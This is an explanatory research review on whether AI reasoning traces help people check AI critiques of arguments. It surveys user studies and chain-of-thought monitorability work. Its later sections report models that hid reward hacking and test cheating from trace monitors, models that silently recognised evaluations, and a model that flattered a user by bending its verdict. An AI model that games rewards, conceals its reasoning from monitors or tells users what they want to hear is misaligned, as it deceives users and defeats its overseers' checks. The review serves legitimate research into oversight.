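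The explanations in that experiment gave details supporting an answer, so they were closer to rationales than to traces, which may include failed attempts. This may be why the results resemble those for the one-sided rationale in the exam study more than those for the trace.

In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, they had the same two ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the other 20, they also had a rating for personality fit. This rating counted more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer, and the researchers told participants that the AI didn't have it.

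Some participants saw the AI's reasoning, edited into a readable form, while others saw only a message that the AI was thinking. When participants had a personality-fit rating that the AI lacked, they ended up agreeing with the AI 77.3% of the time without the reasoning and 81.7% with the longest version. Showing the reasoning also reduced the accuracy they gained from the rating, from 18.2 points to 15.0. Part of that reduction may reflect higher starting accuracy, because the reasoning had slightly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates. But the reasoning contained no information about personality fit, so participants had no good reason to agree with the AI more on the later candidates.

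A shopkeeper in Marsden would be in the same situation. Suppose the critique objects that Marsden differs from Norvale, but the shopkeeper knows that the two towns have almost identical parking and bus routes. A well-written trace is no reason to give that knowledge less weight.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions in decisions about tutoring. Tutors generally over-relied less than lay participants. But when both groups saw written reasoning without the relevant text highlighted, the over-reliance rate was 75% for tutors and 80% for lay participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

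People can also become more sceptical without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and marks the unsupported ones. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and another that had only ordinary citations. They reported trusting the AI less after using the detailed interface, but they changed about as much of its text with either one. Checking claims is tiring, and the participants had limited time. The interface would have looked successful on a questionnaire alone, so studies that only ask people how much they trust an AI can't test the fifth premise.

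### Experiments on contested questions

None of these studies asked people to judge arguments. Very few experiments have used contested questions, and apparently none has compared how well people judge an AI's verdicts on arguments with and without seeing its chain of thought. The closest study is *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable.

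The researchers started with sound reasoning and introduced one kind of error into some of it by removing an important premise or step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Each participant then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
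|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers caught most of the contradictions and inventions but only 39.4% of the omissions. That figure slightly overstates their ability to spot omissions, because 15.5% of readers reported an error when the reasoning had none. The researchers also asked readers directly whether there was an error, a prompt people don't get when they read a trace on their own.

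Readers can easily miss an omission because they supply the missing step without noticing. Suppose the Norvale trace goes straight from "the figures ignore inflation" to "so trade did not grow". It leaves out how much prices rose. If they rose by less than takings did, trade still grew and the conclusion is false. However, Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their omissions may have been steps that readers reasonably thought too obvious to state.

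People who missed an error in the reasoning agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, while those who noticed one agreed less. The researchers measured error detection and agreement without controlling either, so it isn't clear which came first. Readers may lose faith in a verdict when they find a flaw, or they may look for flaws only when they dislike the verdict. In the second case, a reader who already thinks the op-ed is weak is the least likely to notice a bad objection to it.

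Two experiments on debates between AIs offer some support for hearing both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate or a single AI adviser's case for one answer. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after the debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after the adviser's case. People sceptical of the mainstream view improved under both arrangements, and the difference was too small to be conclusive.

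*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people's judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The 16-point rise probably exaggerates the benefit of debate, because the people who read debates started below chance and finished only about nine points above the others.

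The paper also reports that this benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment showed participants a reasoning trace, and both used questions with factual answers. But they suggest that an opposing case matters more than a longer one-sided explanation. An AI critique of an op-ed is usually one-sided, because the user has asked what is wrong with the argument.

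### Why a readable trace can persuade

One reason, Kim and colleagues suggest, is that people often don't engage deeply with an explanation and instead go by how smoothly it reads or whether it sounds expert. Confident wording may have a similar effect. When Park and colleagues changed only the words that expressed certainty, the share of readers reporting an error fell from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm, but the drop was largest for reasoning with missing steps. The confident wording didn't make people agree more with the verdict or say they trusted the system more, so readers may not realize that it affects them.

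Traces also resemble a person thinking aloud. In the integral example from Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then derives the property again. A person who wrote this would probably be careful, and the researchers speculate, without having tested it, that readers may assume the same of the model. That assumption would explain why people trust traces even though, in the experiment with deleted sentences, they could barely tell which steps mattered to the model.

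The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a more general account in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). People don't have time to investigate everything, and Nguyen argues that they often treat a feeling of clarity as a cue to stop. The feeling usually comes with real understanding, but it can also occur without it, and then it stops people from asking the questions that would have exposed the mistake. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything, and the simple numbers that bureaucracies use to rank people and institutions. An AI critique that ends with a score of 3 out of 10 supplies both a tidy explanation and a number.

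The exam study fits this account well. People who felt that a trace had helped them understand the model accepted 84% of its wrong answers. This feeling also did not reliably indicate where an explanation came from. Readers most often said they understood how the AI had reached its answer after reading the one-sided rationale (83.0%), which a different model had written afterward. They said so least often after reading the trace, the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced while reaching its answer.

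In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers compared two AI answers to the same question, one of which drew on better sources or covered more of the topic. They judged the better answer more trustworthy in only 84 of 300 comparisons, and their comments often praised the worse answer for being clearer or more practical.

When the researchers added truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps, workers chose the better answer in 165 comparisons. But the notes were blunt, and some were plain statements that an answer had no traceable origin. Six of the 21 workers made 60% of the judgements, so the numbers may also reflect a few people's tastes.

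### What a competent reader can learn from a trace

Defenders of showing traces can reply that a trace contains warnings that a polished answer leaves out. A reader who understands the subject can notice when a model hesitates, contradicts itself or tries a method that fails. The evidence partly supports them. People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions in the moral reasoning, and inconsistent explanations made people rely less on wrong answers. When readers of the exam traces said that a trace hadn't helped, 56% of the answers were wrong, and the readers rejected most of those wrong answers.

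*Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) reports that reasoning models were less accurate when they wrote longer traces. For Qwen3, sending the 7.5% of questions with the riskiest traces to a human expert cut the error rate from 3% to 1%. The same method didn't help with OpenAI's o3, so a reader would need to know how a particular model behaves before treating a long trace as a warning.

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users of reasoning models said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often, but the study had deliberately recruited people familiar with these systems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined records of ordinary conversations and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims. In one collection of chats, visible reasoning was more strongly associated with disputing an answer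 than with asking for support, and in the other it was the reverse. The records don't show how often the users were right, or how often they checked something elsewhere.

Better presentation might help readers notice more errors. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models divide their reasoning about mathematics into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, premises and result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it uses, and correct it if it is wrong. Participants rated this format as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace. The format makes checking easier in principle, but similar impressions accompanied poor judgement in the exam study, so it should be judged by whether people reject more wrong answers when they use it.

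### Deferring to a reliable critic

Another defence of trusting AI critics can be made even if most readers won't catch the errors. If a critic is usually right, deferring to it may be the best policy for someone who can't check the critique, just as most patients reasonably accept a good doctor's diagnosis.

The exam study provides numbers for this argument too. Let $q$ be the share of an AI's answers that are right, and suppose that readers go on accepting 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as they did with the trace. The share of answers they judge correctly is

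$$0.75q + 0.46(1 - q)$$

Somebody who accepts every answer is right as often as the AI is. This is the better policy once the AI is right more than about 65% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, trace readers judge only 72% of its answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations only 66%. People would presumably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be so reliable. Still, a format that did well in an experiment where half the answers were wrong could do harm with a better model, by leading people to reject right answers.

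The reason to defer in that case is the AI's record, and a reader who has the record needs the trace only to look for exceptions. Anybody can compile a record for exam problems, because they have answer keys. For critiques of op-eds, somebody could record how often a model's factual objections turn out to be true. If the model had been right in 98 of 100 checks, a busy reader could reasonably take its word that the Norvale op-ed has no comparison town. That record would not show how well the model chooses between a 3 and a 5.

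## Tests that show more than reading the trace

Anyone can start a record of how well an AI critic judges op-eds, though few people have one. The easiest test is to change one thing in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. This requires only the verdicts, so it works even on models that hide their traces. Tests on arguments with known flaws take more preparation. Retraining a model to write better traces, or examining its internal activity, is work for developers and for researchers with open-weight models.

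### Changing one thing in the prompt

The Norvale reader told the model that the author was a cycling lobbyist. To find out whether this mattered, the reader can paste the op-ed into a new conversation without the remark. (In the old conversation, the model would see its earlier 3 and might stick to it.) Other tests are just as easy:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the author | An effect of the author's name or job | A bias against the op-ed's style or conclusion |
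| Change "cycling lobbyist" to "economist" | A preference for one kind of author | An effect that both labels share |
| Say "I love this piece", then "I hate this piece" | Flattery | A lean the model has when the user gives no opinion |
| Reverse the order of two arguments | A preference for whichever comes first or second | A bias for or against one of the arguments |
| Repeat the prompt unchanged | Random variation | A bias that is the same every time |

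One pair of scores for a single op-ed proves very little. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of one point from run to run, then ten scores with the remark and ten without it estimate the difference between the averages to within about 0.9 points either way. That would be just enough to detect a full-point drop caused by the word "lobbyist", but it would usually miss a half-point effect.

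If mentioning the author's job turns out to affect the score, the reader can use the average score from the runs that leave it out, since the job isn't part of the argument.

### An audit of 50 arguments

Somebody who plans to use a model regularly needs to test it on many arguments. In this invented example, a newspaper editor asks a model to call each of 50 op-eds sound or weak, first describing the author as an independent researcher and then as a lobbyist. Twelve verdicts change, or 24%. With only 50 op-eds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 36%:

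$$0.24 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.24 \pm 0.12$$

The editor then sends the first set of 50 prompts again, unchanged, and 5 verdicts change. So about 10% of verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, and roughly 5 of the 12 earlier changes would probably have happened without the new label. The label's effect is closer to 7 in 50, or 14%. Without the repeat run, the editor would have attributed all 12 changes to the label. If 12 verdicts had also changed in the repeat run, the first result would have been no evidence of an effect.

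Even the gap between 12 and 5 could be luck. If no op-ed's verdict changed in both comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

The direction of the changes is more revealing. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as a bias only if changes in one direction significantly outnumbered changes in the other. If 10 of the editor's 12 changes went from sound to weak under the "lobbyist" label and 2 went the other way, that would be fairly good evidence of bias, because a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time. A six-six split would look like noise, although the label could still be hurting op-eds on some topics and helping them on others.

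Finally, the editor reads the traces behind the 12 changed verdicts and finds that one mentions the label. About 5 of those verdicts would have changed anyway, so the one mention should be compared with about 7 verdicts, not 12. An editor who had only read the traces would have found one suspicious verdict and missed the rest. Similarly, the rationales in published label-swap experiments rarely mentioned the labels that swayed the judges.

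An audit like this finds only the influences that somebody thought to vary. It also can't show which of two verdicts is right, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

### Arguments with known flaws

To measure accuracy, the editor needs arguments whose faults are already known. One way is to collect 40 arguments that seem sound after careful checking and plant a flaw in half of them, for example by deleting the sentence about a comparison town. The critic then looks at all 40:

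| | Critic reports a serious flaw | Critic reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed arguments | 17 | 3 |
| 20 sound arguments | 6 | 14 |

The critic raised 23 flags and 17 were right, or 74%. But the editor chose to make half the arguments flawed, and the real mix may be quite different. If only one argument in ten is flawed, then 1,000 arguments include 100 flawed ones, of which the critic flags 85, and 900 sound ones, of which it flags 270. The chance that a flag is right is now

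$$\frac{85}{85 + 270} \approx 24\%$$

The critic is no worse than before, but it has many more sound arguments to wrongly flag. When it passes an argument in this setting, that is much stronger evidence that the argument is sound, because only 15 of the 645 arguments it passes (about 2%) are flawed.

Op-eds are probably flawed more often than one time in ten, so 24% may be too low for them. It could be about right for material that experts have already checked, such as textbook chapters. The estimate is also rough because it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which comes from 6 false alarms on only 20 arguments. The true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and that alone would put the estimate anywhere between 15% and 39%.

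The editor should count a flag on a flawed argument only if the critic names the planted flaw. Otherwise a critic that calls every argument weak would get full marks on the flawed half of the test. The sound arguments are harder to mark, since any of them may have a real weakness that the editor missed, and a good critic would lose marks for finding it. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than accidental ones.

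A reader can't verify whether the Norvale op-ed deserves a 3 or a 5, but can check whether the model gives a clearly stronger version a higher average score. For example, the reader can strengthen the op-ed by adding an invented sentence, which reports that takings in three similar towns without closures rose only 2%. If that sentence adds half a point while deleting the word "lobbyist" adds a whole one, the model is giving the author's job more weight than the evidence it criticized the op-ed for lacking, and a trace is unlikely to reveal this.

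### Questioning the critic

When no known answers exist, a reader can still ask the critic to defend its critique. Douglas Walton and other argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, each with a standard set of critical questions. For an argument from analogy, the questions include whether the two cases differ in ways that matter and whether a similar case turned out differently.

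Henselmans and colleagues turned this into a test in September 2026, using nine models' verdicts on the 200 moral dilemmas. For each verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the pattern of argument used and rewrote the standard questions to fit the dilemma. The model that gave the verdict then answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether its answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient, individually and as a whole. The researchers did this separately for the trace and for the justification that followed the verdict.

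Most models did well. Overall, 18.2% of defences failed, meaning that a judge gave them the lowest mark on at least one criterion. GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4.3%, but Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.8%. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, though they would have agreed about 70% of the time if each had failed 18% of the defences at random.

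Claude's poor result is the most instructive. Failing defences were about as long as good ones but contained more words like "might" and "could", and more admissions of doubt. Only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Defences usually failed by qualifying a claim after a question about it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their marking doesn't separate justified concessions from evasive ones. A critic might lose marks for writing "on reflection, the inflation point matters less than I suggested", even though the remark makes it more useful to the Norvale reader.

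Models defended their traces slightly better than their justifications, typically by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because a model defending its trace could also see its justification, but not the other way round. About 8% of the traces argued mainly from consequences, compared with 16% of the justifications, so reading only the justifications would give a distorted idea of how these models reason about morality.

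High marks on this test show that a model can defend its verdict, but a good debater can defend even a bad verdict. To check whether the model would do the same, the reader can ask it to defend a plainly false objection, such as that the op-ed never mentions shop takings. If it defends that just as smoothly, its smooth defence of the original objections is little evidence that they are sound.

The questions are still useful for making vague objections specific. The weakest part of the Norvale critique is the claim that Marsden is different. If the reader asks which differences would affect shop takings, and in which direction, the model might reply that most of Marsden's customers arrive by car, which the reader can check.

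### Training models to write more informative traces

Developers can also try to fix the traces themselves. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for traces that let a reader predict what the model would have answered to a different prompt. Their method works like this:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and answers it again without the cue.
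2. A second model reads the first trace and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to say openly whether the cue affected it, and tries again until the prediction comes out right or it has failed ten times.
4. Training then makes the good traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The method aims to make the trace show when the model follows a cue, not to stop the model from following cues. With it, a monitor reading the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a set of logic problems could detect 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting for honesty worked much less well. The best of several prompts told a Qwen model exactly how the researchers would test its traces, but the model still scored 25 points below the trained version on a combined measure of the monitor's detections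 and false alarms.

In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion in its trace, then argued that eating the donut was rude but minor, and answered no. After training, the model reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. The trace now includes the verdict the model would have given without the cue, which is about as much as an auditor could want from it.

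The gains were much smaller in other tests. When Hase and Potts changed the question itself instead of adding a cue, for example by asking for the least likely option rather than the most likely, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training also made little difference for cues that count against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The monitor's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. The word "lobbyist" counts against the op-ed, so it may be the kind of cue for which this training made little difference.

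Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took a different approach that needs no planted cues. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. Each trace earns a reward according to how much better it predicts its own output than the other traces do:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

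Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ is one of the $n$ traces, $o_i$ is the output that followed it, and $|o_i|$ is the length of that output in tokens. For example, one of four traces about the op-ed might lead to a 3. If the model gives a 3 with probability 80% after that trace, and 20%, 10% and 10% after the others, the average is 30%. For a one-token output, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. If all four traces were the same boilerplate, the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from developing a private code.

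The researchers tried this on a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it. The training raised the share of cheating caught by a monitor reading the model's traces from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated in 26.6% of cases instead of 86.3%. Rewarding longer traces raised detection to only 3.9%.

The improvement was slight on ethical judgements, the task tested that was closest to assessing an op-ed. The researchers looked for passages that moved the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before training, only 15% of the traces from gpt-oss-20b contained such a passage, compared with 42% of a larger model's traces on graduate-level science questions. Training raised gpt-oss-20b's share to 18%, a difference well within the margin of error, and nearly doubled the length of its traces.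 The judgements concerned everyday behaviour rather than arguments, but the results add to the suspicion that a trace often has little effect on this kind of judgement.

The bigger problem for auditing the Norvale critique is that a trace ending "so 3 out of 10" predicts the score very well, whether or not the word "lobbyist" made the flaws seem serious. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues proved in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that carrying it isn't enough. They also worried that models might earn the reward by copying the answer into the trace. In the newer experiments, deleting such copies hardly affected the results.

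Training on traces can easily backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the traces. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly) that the model's trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The share mentioned stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training had no access to the traces. Hase and Potts reward admissions, which should be safer than punishing bad thoughts, and Anwar and colleagues don't use a monitor's judgments at all. But nobody yet knows how well either improvement would last through the rest of a commercial model's training.

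Other trends are making traces less useful. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning done without a trace. They also report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what their traces contain. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

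### Looking inside the model

If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, researchers can try to read its internal activity instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

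*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a short description in words. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot.

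Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. The result also matters for simpler tests that plant flaws in an argument, because a critic that recognizes the test might look harder for flaws than it would in an ordinary op-ed.

A description from this tool is still text that a model wrote, and nothing in the training directly requires it to be faithful. An auditor who finds it plausible has the same problem as one reading the trace, because plausible text may be unfaithful. A model can also represent information without using it. If the prompt contains the word "lobbyist", the model's internal activity will almost certainly reflect that, even if the word has no effect on the score. To show an effect, researchers would have to do the equivalent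 of the label swap inside the model, by altering that part of the activity and checking whether the score changes.

Ordinary users of Claude or ChatGPT can't do any of this, because they have no access to the models' internal activity. Users of open-weight models can try, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for several of those models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, offer code and an online demonstration of another tool, the J++ lens, which picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The UK AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

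### Using the trace to choose the tests

The trace is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read traces outperformed monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer traces were usually more informative.

Much of a trace's value to someone auditing a critique is that it suggests what to test, since an op-ed has too many features that might sway a model to vary them all. If the Norvale trace remarks that the piece "reads like campaign material", the auditor can rewrite it in neutral prose and ask for a new score. The users who saw Grok 4 search for Elon Musk's opinions had a similar lead. Such a remark may turn out to have had no effect, and the label swap is still worth running when the trace contains no such remark.

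The trace may also contain objections that the model left out of its answer, such as a passing question about whether the 9% included shops that closed during the year. The reader can look for the answer in the op-ed or in Norvale's published figures.
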